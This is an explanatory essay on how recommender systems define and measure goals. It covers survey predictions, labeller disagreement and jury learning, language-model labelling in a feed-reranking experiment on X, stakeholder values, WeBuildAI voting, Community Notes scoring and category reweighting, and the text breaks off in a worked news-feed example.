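One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation in the answers. If the answers had a correlation of 0.6 with real value, and the predictions were related to value only through the answers, the predictions would have a correlation of about 0.12 with value.

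A correlation of 0.2 between predictions and answers is weak but still useful, because a recommender chooses a few items from many. Suppose it shows the 1% of candidates with the highest predictions. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, those items' predictions average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. People's answers about those items would then average about half a standard deviation above the mean answer (0.2 × 2.7 = 0.54).

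This assumes that the correlation reflects differences between items, but it may partly reflect differences between people. Suppose half the users say yes to 65% of items and the other half to 45%, whatever the items are. A model given only each user's half would also reach a correlation of 0.2, but it would give all the candidates for one user the same score, so it could not rank them. An operator should therefore check whether the model can tell apart two items that the same person judged.

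A model that predicts survey answers can also end up favoring engagement if its inputs include engagement data. If finishing a video is the best available predictor of a yes, the model will give high scores to videos that people tend to finish. Some of these will be what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreish, meaning that people keep watching after they have stopped wanting to. The survey can correct this only if enough people answer about such videos and the model has an input that distinguishes them from the rest.

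### Who answers, and what the question asks

Many people ignore surveys. If they did so at random, the operator would only need to ask more people, but the decision to answer may depend on what the answer would be. In a made-up example, viewers who liked a cooking video are more willing to respond than those who didn't, while a political video mostly draws responses from annoyed viewers:

| | Cooking video | Political video |
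|---|---|---|
| Viewers who are satisfied | 50% | 60% |
| Satisfied viewers who respond | 4% | 2% |
| Dissatisfied viewers who respond | 2% | 4% |
| **Satisfaction in the survey** | **67%** | **43%** |

The political video satisfied more viewers but did much worse in the survey. If satisfied viewers had been twice as likely as dissatisfied ones to respond for both videos, both figures would have been too high, but the survey would have ranked the videos correctly. Pollsters often correct for non-response by giving more weight to groups that respond less, such as young men. This wouldn't help here, because satisfied and dissatisfied viewers of the same age and sex respond at different rates. The operator could pay a random group enough that nearly all of them answer, and compare their answers with the volunteers'.

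People who do answer may want to make a good impression (social desirability bias). Someone who enjoys celebrity feuds may not admit that reading about one was worth her time. Survey researchers have long dealt with this by asking indirectly. Several workshop participants had found that answers differ significantly depending on whether people are asked how angry a post made them or how angry it would make others. But the indirect question measures what the respondent believes about other people. She may be wrong about them, and the platform still doesn't learn what she herself values.

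The answer options matter too. Participants said that it was hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. YouTube once used a scale with only one negative option: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

Because wording affects answers so much, a platform can also choose the question to get the result it wants. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several companies tried different wordings to find questions whose answers correlated with their existing measures of quality. They add that a company can find an innocuous question to justify a more controversial intervention. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of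 misinformation. If so, the correlation would not be independent evidence for either measure. The users who answered also could not have known that they were helping to decide which posts Facebook would demote.

### What surveys have changed

The published effects are modest. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used the model in ranking. People's agreement that posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%.

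Answers to broader questions are much harder to move. Facebook redesigned its ranking around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, and the share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and a group Facebook had kept on the old one for six months. Large changes to ranking have typically moved such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A platform needs about 6,300 respondents in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 reliably, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. Well-being also depends on health, work and family, so it isn't surprising that the order of posts makes little difference within a few months. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on well-being or polarization. An experiment on individual users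 doesn't capture, for instance, how publishers change what they write in response to the ranking.

Companies care most about whether people keep using the product. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. There is some public evidence for item quality scores, which don't depend on who is looking at the item. Facebook removed several quality terms, including the one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were slightly more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active, so a test of a few weeks would have been misleading.

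### When labellers disagree

Surveys suit goals that users can judge for themselves. Toxicity and misinformation also concern people other than the reader, and platforms usually rely on paid labellers to identify them. These labellers often disagree. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web pages they assessed.

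Gordon and colleagues used a public dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4. If every rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, the raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. Some of this disagreement is only about degree, since ratings of 0 and "slightly toxic" count as opposites.

The usual procedure is to take a majority vote on each comment and train a model to predict the result, so dissenting labels are left out of both training and testing. According to research that Gordon and colleagues cite, a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 against majority labels scored only 0.73 when the test properly accounted for the minority's labels. A score of 1 means the classifier always ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

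Majority voting produces a biased label when the groups that disagree are unequal in size. Suppose 80% of women and 30% of men would call a certain insult toxic. If 30% of the labellers are women, 45% of all labellers will call it toxic, and a majority vote will usually label it harmless. With equal numbers of women and men, the figure would be 55%, and the vote would usually label it toxic. Labellers can also mistake another group's ordinary speech for hostility. More labels from the same pool wouldn't correct either mistake.

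Jury learning makes the operator choose whose judgment the classifier should predict. It works like this:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual labeller would rate any comment. It uses the text, the labeller's earlier ratings, and information such as gender, age and political affiliation.
2. The operator specifies a jury, for instance six women and six men. The jury can depend on the subject, with more women for comments about women's issues.
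3. The system draws many juries that fit the description from the pool of labellers, and predicts each juror's rating.
4. It takes the median of the juries' decisions as the verdict, and reports how many juries decided otherwise.

The first step uses a method from recommender systems, which predict how a particular person would rate a particular film. Most people labelled only about 20 comments, so the model also uses data about others in the same groups, while still allowing each person to differ from them. On the scale from 0 to 4, its predictions for individuals were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating of a comment for everyone.

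Eighteen moderators of online communities then put together their own juries. These had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as juries with the dataset's makeup would have had, and they changed the classification of 14% of comments. So the choice of jury matters in practice, at least when moderators like these make it. But the 31.5-fold increase also reflects how few non-binary people had labelled the data, and all the extra seats would depend on the opinions of those few. The jurors' votes are also predictions, since none of the jurors has read the comment. Taking the median of many juries removes much of the error in individual predictions, but, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, it does little to correct an error that affects most jurors.

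### Some concepts are softer than others

In *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation*, Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou (2021) measured how much people disagree about different descriptions of films. They call a property a soft attribute if it isn't a fact everyone can agree on, but it still makes sense to say that one item has more of it than another. They use "soft" to refer to disagreement between people, whereas a soft metric is soft because data sets its meaning.

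The team took 60 attributes, such as "predictable", "artsy" and "violent", from recorded conversations about films. They showed each rater a reference film and usually ten others, all of which she had said she had seen. For "violent", she sorted the others into films that were less violent than the reference film, about as violent, or more violent. Comparisons avoid the problem that people differ in what they call "violent". Each sorting also gives many comparisons. If a rater puts three films in the first group, four in the second and three in the third, her answers put 39 pairs of films in order and leave 10 tied, counting pairs that include the reference film. The raters sorted 5,991 sets of films, about 100 for each attribute, which gave 249,863 comparisons, about a fifth of them ties.

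For each attribute, Balog and colleagues calculated how well different raters agreed on the order of the same two films. Most pairs had only two judgments. By the paper's formula, two opposite judgments score 0.5 and any other two score 1, so it is possible to work out roughly how often raters contradicted each other:

| Attribute | Agreement score | Film pairs with opposite judgments (approximate) |
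|---|---|---|
| Scary | 0.962 | 8% |
| Violent | 0.946 | 11% |
| Romantic | 0.885 | 23% |
| Original | 0.808 | 38% |
| Boring | 0.791 | 42% |
| Overrated | 0.766 | 47% |

Raters who answered at random would contradict each other about half the time. One person's judgment of "overrated" therefore barely predicts another's, while a single rater's judgment of "scary" is a good guide to what most people think. An operator could use one common score for scariness but would need a separate score for each user for boredom. The models tested in the paper give everyone the same score, and they did worse on attributes that raters agreed on less.

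The way researchers collect labels can hide this difficulty. The usual test measures how well a system ranks films that people have given a certain tag above films without it. A simple search of film reviews scored 0.80 on that test, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. On the new comparisons, the same method scored 0.11. It could find films that people had tagged as violent, but was little better than chance at picking the more violent of two films. A model trained on the comparisons scored 0.485, and came close to its best performance with judgments from about 20 raters per attribute.

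*Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways people can disagree about an attribute, subjectivity of degree and subjectivity of sense. Two viewers differ in degree if they agree on which films are more violent but disagree about how much violence is too much. They differ in sense if one uses "funny" to mean slapstick and the other uses it to mean dry wit, so they rank the films differently. An operator can handle differences of degree by giving each user her own threshold, but differences of sense require a separate measure for each meaning.

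Göpfert and colleagues look for these meanings in an ordinary recommender, which represents each film by a list of numbers learned from users' ratings. They search for a direction in those numbers that separates the films people tagged as funny from the rest, and they allow different groups of users to have different directions. If they find no direction, they conclude that the attribute is of little use for expressing preferences. That rule is sensible for "funny" but would be a bad one for a goal such as accuracy, because viewers may rate a misleading documentary as highly as an honest one.

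### Language models as labellers

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and new posts enter a feed every minute. Language models can now read each post as it arrives and judge it against a written definition. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants agreed that this was likely to make measuring quality cheaper and faster. The participants left open how to keep people involved in moderation decisions about individual posts.

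The best-known test is a field experiment on X, reported by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). It needed no cooperation from X because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their algorithmic feed, about 35 posts at a time, and sent it to the researchers' server. A small model picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, chosen for its speed, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it expressed dislike of the opposing party's supporters, support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four yeses counted as "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity" (AAPA). They made up about a third of the political posts and 10.6% of all posts participants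 saw.

The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. For three days the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it moved AAPA posts far down the feed for one group and added such posts to the feed of another. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged order. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), both in a survey afterwards and in short questions that appeared among the posts, where they also rated their emotions. The differences from the control groups were:

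| | Less AAPA | More AAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The changes in warmth afterwards were about two points on a 100-point scale, which Piccardi and colleagues compare to about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties. The 95% confidence interval for the first change runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody measured warmth again after that. Still, the order of the posts probably caused the difference, because participants were assigned at random, the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, and about three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension.

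The evidence that such a change doesn't reduce engagement is weaker. None of the differences in engagement was statistically significant, but participants who saw less AAPA spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in the control group. A 10% drop would matter to a company, and the experiment was too small to tell whether it was real.

Reranking is appealing partly because it leaves every post in the feed for people who scroll far enough. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University, explaining that removal might raise concerns about censorship. Jia and others had tested the idea earlier in the laboratory, in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023). Moving such posts down or removing them reduced partisan animosity compared with an engagement-based feed, while content warnings backfired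 among conservatives. However, the reranked feeds did no better than a chronological one, so part of the benefit may come from not ranking by engagement.

More recent systems score posts against many values instead of one. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels the basic human values that each post expresses, and a weighted sum of the labels determines the post's place in the feed. If a user gives caring a weight of 2 and power a weight of −1, a post that scores 2 for caring and 0 for power gets 4, and a post that scores 1 for caring and 3 for power gets −1. The system can also learn the weights from data. Epstein and colleagues used similar labels in their study of X.

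*Alexandria* (2025) reranks feeds by values chosen from a library. The language model that labelled the posts agreed with human raters about 81% of the time on whether a post expressed a value. Language models were also shown a reranked feed next to the ordinary one, and they correctly picked the reranked feed 71.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the reranking has a visible effect, but it is weak evidence that people would see their values in the result, because the language model judging the feeds may share the mistakes of the one that labelled the posts.

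Few users may set the weights even when they can. On most platforms in the workshop, no more than a few percent of people used any ranking control other than following accounts. Use also depends heavily on the default. According to a 2021 Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn hiding on, but 35% kept them hidden when hiding was the default. Stray and colleagues add that controls can make users more satisfied even if they have no effect, so a fair test of such a system would give some people sliders that don't change the ranking.

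### When the goal is a prompt

A prompt has advantages over a dataset because anyone can read it and an operator can change the definition in an afternoon without paying for new labels. But most of the definition's meaning still comes from data. The prompt in the X experiment defined partisan animosity as "dislike for opposing partisans", and what counts as dislike depends on what GPT-3.5 learned from its training text. If the researchers had replaced the model but kept the prompt, the measure would have changed. The measure is therefore still a soft metric as defined above, but the operator did not choose the training data and cannot inspect it.

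Small choices in a prompt can also greatly affect the labels. The experiment defined "social distance" as resistance to personal contact with supporters of the other party, but the prompt added that such messages may contain terms that increase distrust, insecurity, hate or prejudice. The model could therefore apply this label to a hateful post that has nothing to do with personal contact. Social distance was among the most common of the eight factors, and it tended to occur together with partisan animosity, general distrust of people and biased evaluation of political facts. Four factors are enough for the AAPA label, so a post with these four could be moved down the feed even if it didn't support violence or any undemocratic practice.

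An operator that uses a prompt still needs human labels to test it, but far fewer than it would need to train a model. To estimate an agreement rate of about 80% to within three percentage points, it needs roughly 700 posts. With five labels each, that is 3,500 labels, compared with 538,100 in the toxicity dataset. The operator should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt, and compare the result with how well people agree with each other. Piccardi and colleagues report that, with the prompts for the eight factors, the model's accuracy was similar to the level of agreement among trained annotators.

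The test also has to resemble the real feed, because wrong flags make up a larger share of all flags when the concept is rare. Suppose 106 of every 1,000 posts are truly AAPA, and the model correctly labels 90% of the posts that are AAPA and 90% of those that aren't. It will correctly flag 95 posts and wrongly flag 89, so almost half of the posts it moves down will be mistakes. If a perfect filter first removes everything that isn't political, leaving 320 posts, the model will wrongly flag only 21. The X experiment used a small model as a filter to save time and money, but it would also have prevented many errors.

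A better language model than GPT-3.5 would misread fewer posts, but it couldn't settle disagreements between people who read the same post correctly. A yes-or-no label hides those disagreements, just as a majority vote does. In the X experiment, the model classed 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as AAPA, and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds. Republicans may have seen more hostile posts, or the model may have been more likely to class a post as hostile if it used conservative language. To tell which, researchers would have to ask Republicans and Democrats to label the same posts from both kinds of feed, and check whether the model's labels match one group's more closely than the other's.

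## Whose goals the data represents

Most of the data described so far comes from people who receive recommendations. A listener on a music service leaves a record every time she plays or skips a song. A singer leaves far fewer records, and her uploads and royalty payments show little about what she wants from the service. The owner of a small concert hall, whose bookings depend on which singers become popular, may leave none.

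In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) distinguish six kinds of stakeholder. Consumers receive the recommendations, providers supply the items, and the system stakeholder is the organisation that runs the recommender. Upstream stakeholders contribute to items without supplying them, such as the writer of a song that someone else records. Downstream stakeholders, such as concert halls, are affected by consumers' choices. Third parties, such as an agency that enforces the law against discrimination in hiring, have an interest in the system but no direct contact with it.

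### Who leaves a record

Suppose a music service collects a million judgments of its recommendations from listeners, a thousand from artists and none from concert halls, then fits a model to all the judgments. The artists supply about 0.1% of the data, so a model could get every one of their judgments wrong and still be 99.9% accurate. If engineers count every row equally, listeners as a group matter a thousand times as much as artists, even if nobody at the service decided that they should.

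If the engineers gave each artist's judgment a thousand times the weight, a few unusual artists would have a large effect on the result. Weighting also can't help the concert halls, which have no rows in the data. The problem is worse for researchers outside the company. Burke and colleagues note that the usual research datasets contain little or no information about anyone but consumers, so it is hard even to calculate realistically how revenue is divided among providers.

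Platforms learn what some providers want. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Airbnb hosts, who reveal their preferences when they accept or refuse guests. On social media, a company that pays to promote a post can specify the audience it wants. Providers who do neither have no comparable way to tell the platform what they want. Many systems ignore providers' preferences.

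A recommender arguably ought to serve its users first, since nobody would use it otherwise. Abdollahpouri and colleagues agree that a focus on users is appropriate, but point out that companies already consider other interests. Spotify, for instance, states that commercial considerations such as the cost of content may influence its recommendations. Users can also affect each other when they compete for the same item. Recommending a job to one applicant can reduce another's chance of getting it, a loss that clicks on the job advertisement don't record.

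### From values to measures

Burke and colleagues propose starting with the stakeholders and working towards the data. A value, in their terms, is a general standard by which someone judges actions, such as well-being or fairness. A goal is a more specific objective that serves the value in a particular setting. A measure shows how far the system achieves the goal. Their hypothetical music service has goals and measures like these:

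| Stakeholder | Goals | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Artist or songwriter | Income, reputation | Royalties, exposure, inclusion in playlists |
| Record label | Income, a larger market, product planning | Revenue, exposure, consumption trends |
| Streaming service | Income, customer loyalty | Revenue, customer retention, user feedback |
| Listener | Enjoyment, well-being, personal development | Ratings, reviews, musical knowledge, sharing |
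| Concert venue | Income, a larger market, planning its schedule | Ticket and merchandise sales, concertgoers' feedback |

The service could calculate some of these measures today, because it has records of the royalties it pays and how many customers stay. It would need the venue to share ticket sales, and some kind of test to measure whether anyone's knowledge of music had grown. If it uses only the measures it already has, it will again favour the people in its logs.

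Burke and colleagues follow one artist's values all the way to a formula. She values connection with a community, so her goal is to build an audience. Building one takes a long time, so they suggest a short-term measure:

m = n / A

A is the number of people who already listen to an artist more than a set number of times a month. n is the number of other people who are recommended one of her songs and play it to the end. A newcomer with 200 regular listeners and 50 new ones scores 0.25. A star with 2 million regular listeners and 100,000 new ones scores 0.05. This low score needn't worry her, because most people already know her music.

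The formula would divide by zero for an artist with no regular listeners, who may need the recommender most. It also counts someone who let the song run while cooking. Burke and colleagues call the metric speculative and say that stakeholders should check whether any such measure reflects their goals and distinguishes good results from bad ones. But they cite research in which practitioners reported having little freedom to consult stakeholders widely, even when they thought doing so would be valuable.

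The operator may then want to combine the measures into one score. It could use a weighted sum, or set a minimum for some measures and maximize the others. It could also show experts pairs of results, such as high revenue with low diversity and the reverse, and train a model on their choices. The combined score would then also be a soft metric, with the experts' choices as its data.

### Asking the people behind an archive

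Where stakeholders leave no useful logs, researchers can ask them about their goals. *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald, 2025) describes focus groups for Monasterium.net, an online archive of more than 685,000 documents that specialises in medieval charters. The researchers held five one-hour sessions in March 2025, each with five experts. The groups represented archivists and librarians, organisations that supply the collections, the platform's developers and directors, researchers and students who use it, and publishers who use the results.

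Every group wanted recommendations to be relevant and to suit the context of a person's research, though they understood this differently. Transparency and trust also had broad support. Participants across the groups strongly rejected popularity as a criterion. One from the publishing group asked, "Why do I care if the charter is trending or not?" But someone from the platform side thought popular documents might help newcomers find their way around.

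The participants disagreed on other questions. Some wanted every archive to have equal visibility, and others wanted the best documents to stand out. Some researchers wanted only charters that matched their search, while others hoped for unexpected ones. One participant from the supplying organisations worried that the data perpetuated the interests of 19th- and early 20th-century scholars. A recommender trained on such a collection might serve goals that none of its current users chose.

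Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues derived eight proposed measures and arranged them by stage of research:

| Stage | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Coherence of a research path; balanced representation of collections |
| Interaction | Fit with the user's changing context; effectiveness of user controls |
| Integration | Relevance adjusted for the quality of catalogue data; insight into links between documents |
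| Impact | Use of recommended items in research; balance across stakeholders' priorities |

The team has only outlined these metrics and has tested none of them. The authors say the metrics still need implementation and user studies. Some would take years to assess, because a charter that someone finds today may not appear in a published article for a long time. The last measure would weight each group's satisfaction, so the dispute over whether to favor equal visibility or quality would become a dispute about the weights.

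The focus groups gave archivists and publishers a say that click data couldn't have. But the team picked its 25 participants from over 70 candidates for their expertise and connection to the archive, and acknowledges that non-expert users and third parties were underrepresented. Non-experts, such as amateurs tracing their family history, might want quite different things.

### Letting models of people vote

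Focus groups can identify a conflict without deciding what the system should do about it. One way to decide is to learn a model of each stakeholder's preferences and let the models vote on every new case. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) developed this approach for moral dilemmas. The best-known practical trial is the food-donation system that Stray and colleagues mention. *WeBuildAI* (2019) describes how Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked on it for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries.

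The charity's dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas could mean longer drives, so the choice of recipient involved a conflict between fairness and efficiency. Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants from among the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors, 15 of whom completed every individual session. The procedure had four steps:

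1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients. Eight factors described them, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation.
2. A model learned how much weight the participant gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and later choose between the two.
3. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients. The Borda rule combined the rankings: with 100 options, a first place earns 99 points, a second place 98 and a last place none.
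4. A dispatcher saw the twelve recipients with the most points, together with an explanation, and made the final choice.

On 50 new comparisons, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of participants' answers, compared with 78% for the participants' own rules. The learned models ranged from 56% to 94%, and half of them reached the "roughly 90%" that *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* reports for this project. Ten of the 15 participants chose their learned model. One man kept his own rule even though it predicted 76% of his answers and the model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. His case again raises the question of whether to follow stated or revealed preferences, but here he could decide for himself.

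When Lee and colleagues ran the combined algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants also considered it fair. Past records can't show whether the recipients would have accepted the food or whether enough volunteers would have agreed to drive.

The result of a vote depends on who votes and how much each vote counts. All but one of the participants thought that stakeholder groups should have unequal influence. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since only three staff members took part, each had about 15% of the votes. The people who ate the food had no vote, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually didn't know how the food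 reached them, and that the charity had no contact details for them for privacy reasons.

That was a reasonable substitute for a first trial, and Lee and colleagues intended to include more groups later. The participants also set the weights themselves, although the people who were absent had no part in this. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) mentions WeBuildAI's voting as a possible way to govern AI systems built from many people's models, and raises the possibility of an alternative, weighting decisions by contribution. In Pittsburgh, that might have favoured the donors, and it would still have given no weight to the people who ate the food.

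Using the Borda rule is a further choice, because it counts only where each option falls in people's rankings and ignores how much each person gains or loses. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) considers rules that combine the benefits themselves and differ in how much they favour the worst-off. Suppose one option gives two people benefits of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The ordinary average is higher for the first option (5 against 4), but the geometric mean, the square root of the two benefits multiplied together, is higher for the second (4 against 3). In the paper's simulations, some of which use the preferences of 18 WeBuildAI stakeholders, a program can learn which kind of rule lies behind a set of judgments, though it can't learn from those judgments which rule would be right.

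Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, make a more basic objection. Using school assignment as their example, they argue that ranking a fixed set of options gives people an insufficient and unequal voice. A parent can rank five schools but cannot say that all five need more money. Similarly, a food pantry could express a view on who should get the next delivery but could not ask for a refrigerator. Lee and colleagues would reply that an algorithm needs numbers and that earlier interviews with stakeholders had supplied the factors. That reply defends voting as a way to run an allocation system, but it doesn't answer people who want to change what there is to allocate.

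The charity now uses a simpler tool. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, it removes organisations that are closed or can't accept the food, then moves up those that are near the donor or haven't received anything for a while. The description doesn't mention voting. The team wanted to include statistics on food insecurity, but left them out because not every area measures it consistently. The ranking therefore used distance and delivery history, which the software already recorded, but not the most direct evidence of need.

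### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, doesn't assign votes to groups. Contributors write notes and rate each other's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The algorithm looks for notes that appeal to people who normally disagree. According to X's public documentation, its core is a matrix factorization, a method that explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each user and each item:

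predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and i_u measures how generously a user rates. The factors f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the model learns from the ratings without data on anyone's politics. If the user and the note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive and the predicted rating rises. The note intercept, i_n, is the approval that remains after the model accounts for generous raters and shared viewpoints. In the basic version, X shows a note to everyone if it has at least five ratings and its intercept reaches 0.40.

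Suppose 80% of a note's raters are on the left and 20% are on the right, with factors of 1 and −1, and that μ + i_u is 0.3 for all of them:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on the left | 95% | 75% |
| Approval on the right | 20% | 75% |
| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note factor (f_n) | 0.375 | 0 |
| Note intercept (i_n) | 0.275 | 0.45 |

Note A has the higher average, but only note B passes the threshold. The real algorithm also penalises large values, more heavily for intercepts than for factors, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoints where possible. X has since added more models and checks.

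This standard is hard to meet. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed about 1.7 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that more than 90% never reached the public. Some of those were presumably poor or unnecessary, so the figure doesn't show how many useful notes the rule suppressed. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) estimates that once a note appeared on a post, it reduced later reposts by about 46%. Over the post's whole lifetime the reduction was only about 12%, because much of the spread happened before the note appeared.

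The procedure treats agreement across the main divide as the test of a good note. A correct note will fail if one side refuses to accept it, and a note about a rumour that only a small community understands may fail too. The raters also determine the main divide. If most of them argue about national politics, the model will find that division and may miss others, such as one between tenants and landlords.

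Supporters answer that a company has no good claim to decide what is true, that a single faction can't easily publish a note, and that anyone can inspect the code and the ratings. These arguments are strong for labels on other people's posts, where a wrong decision could look like censorship, but weaker for ranking a whole feed, because people may reasonably want items that their opponents dislike.

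### Changing what the model learns or shows

An operator can also change a recommender's training examples without changing its design. *A Data-Centric Multi-Objective Learning Framework for Responsible Recommendation Systems* (Huang, Lian and colleagues, 2023) does this for accuracy, revenue, fairness and popularity. To increase revenue, the system gives expensive items more weight in training. For fairness, it finds the category of items with the least accurate recommendations after each pass through the data, then shows the model more examples from that category. For popularity, it gives more weight to items whose share of recommendations is below a target.

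While this happens, a controller protects accuracy by giving it more weight if the model's prediction error rises above a preset level.

The team tested the method on Amazon reviews and Xbox video-game purchases. With the stronger of two standard models on the Xbox data, the share of users whose next purchase appeared among their top ten recommendations barely changed, from 25.99% to 25.96%. For the worst-served category, that share rose from 7.84% to 14.12%, and the measure of revenue rose by 11%. Accuracy never fell by more than 2.8% in any test. The tests only measured predictions of past behaviour, so they don't show how customers or game developers would have responded.

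Most of the normative choices are made in defining the goals. For example, a category can do better because its bestsellers reach more people, while its small producers gain nothing. In the experiments, the popularity target was each item group's share of past interactions, so the method stopped the model from exaggerating existing inequalities but did nothing to reduce them. And because the controller protects accuracy, the other goals can advance only as far as consumers' past behaviour allows. Huang and colleagues can reply that operators may set any target they like, and that a company is unlikely to adopt new goals if its recommendations might suddenly get much worse. Both points are fair, but the operator still has to justify the target.

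Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, avoid retraining altogether. They start with the probability that a user will choose each article and adjust it by category:

new probability ∝ old probability × (target share of the category / current share of the category)

The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. If sport has 30% of the model's total probability and the target is 15%, the method halves the score of every sports article, which leaves the reader's preferences among those articles unchanged. The operator can also weaken the change by mixing the old and new probabilities.

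The method, NAILS, is named after label shift, in which the proportions of different categories change while everything within each category stays the same. Kruse and colleagues make the same assumption about users and articles. They also keep the mix of users fixed, so the output only approximates the target.

They tested two targets on data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. One was the mix of categories in the lists of available articles, which editors had put together. The other gave every category an equal share. For individual readers' top ten articles, NAILS reduced the distance from the editorial mix only slightly, from 3.80 to 3.42 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. An older method, CaliRec, which builds each list to fit the target, reached 0.50. But across all readers' recommendations combined, NAILS came closer to the editorial mix than CaliRec did. Which method is better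 therefore depends on whether editors want every reader to see their mix or only want it across the whole audience.

The editorial target slightly improved click prediction, and the equal target generally made it worse. Kruse and colleagues didn't run a live test. They don't claim that their method is always superior, and they leave the choice of target to the publisher.

Neither target is neutral. The editorial mix is what editors published, which may already reflect what readers click on. Equal shares depend on the choice of categories. The paper's comparison has nine, including consumption, income and private finance, so articles about money would get a third of the space. If the newspaper merged those three categories, they would get a seventh. The best defence of the method is that its target is a short list of percentages, which a reader or reporter can understand and object to much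 more easily than a set of training weights.

### Three procedures for one local news feed

Suppose a regional news app has to choose its top story. Readers mostly want crime and sport, editors want people to know about local government, and small publishers want an audience for their reporting. If each group has one vote, the Borda rule gives:

| Story | Readers | Editors | Small publishers | Total |
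|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Football match | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Council budget | 1 | 3 | 2 | **6** |
| Village bus route | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The council budget wins, although no reader would have put it near the top. If readers had more than half the votes and the other two groups shared the rest equally, the burglary would win.

The result also depends on which stories are on the ballot. Suppose the large daily paper adds three more burglary stories, and every group ranks them directly below the original one. With seven options, the original burglary story gets 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 points and the council budget gets 1 + 6 + 5 = 12. The paper has changed the winner without anyone changing their mind. The app could group similar stories before the vote, but someone would then have to decide what counts as similar.

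The method behind Community Notes would produce a different winner. Say the app collects ratings from 10,000 readers, 20 editors and 30 small publishers. Editors and publishers are 0.5% of the raters, so the model will learn its scale of viewpoints almost entirely from readers. If the main division is between the city and the villages, with equal numbers of raters on each side and the same baseline of 0.3, the result might be:

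| Story | Approval in the city | Approval in the villages | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football match | 80% | 70% | **0.45** |
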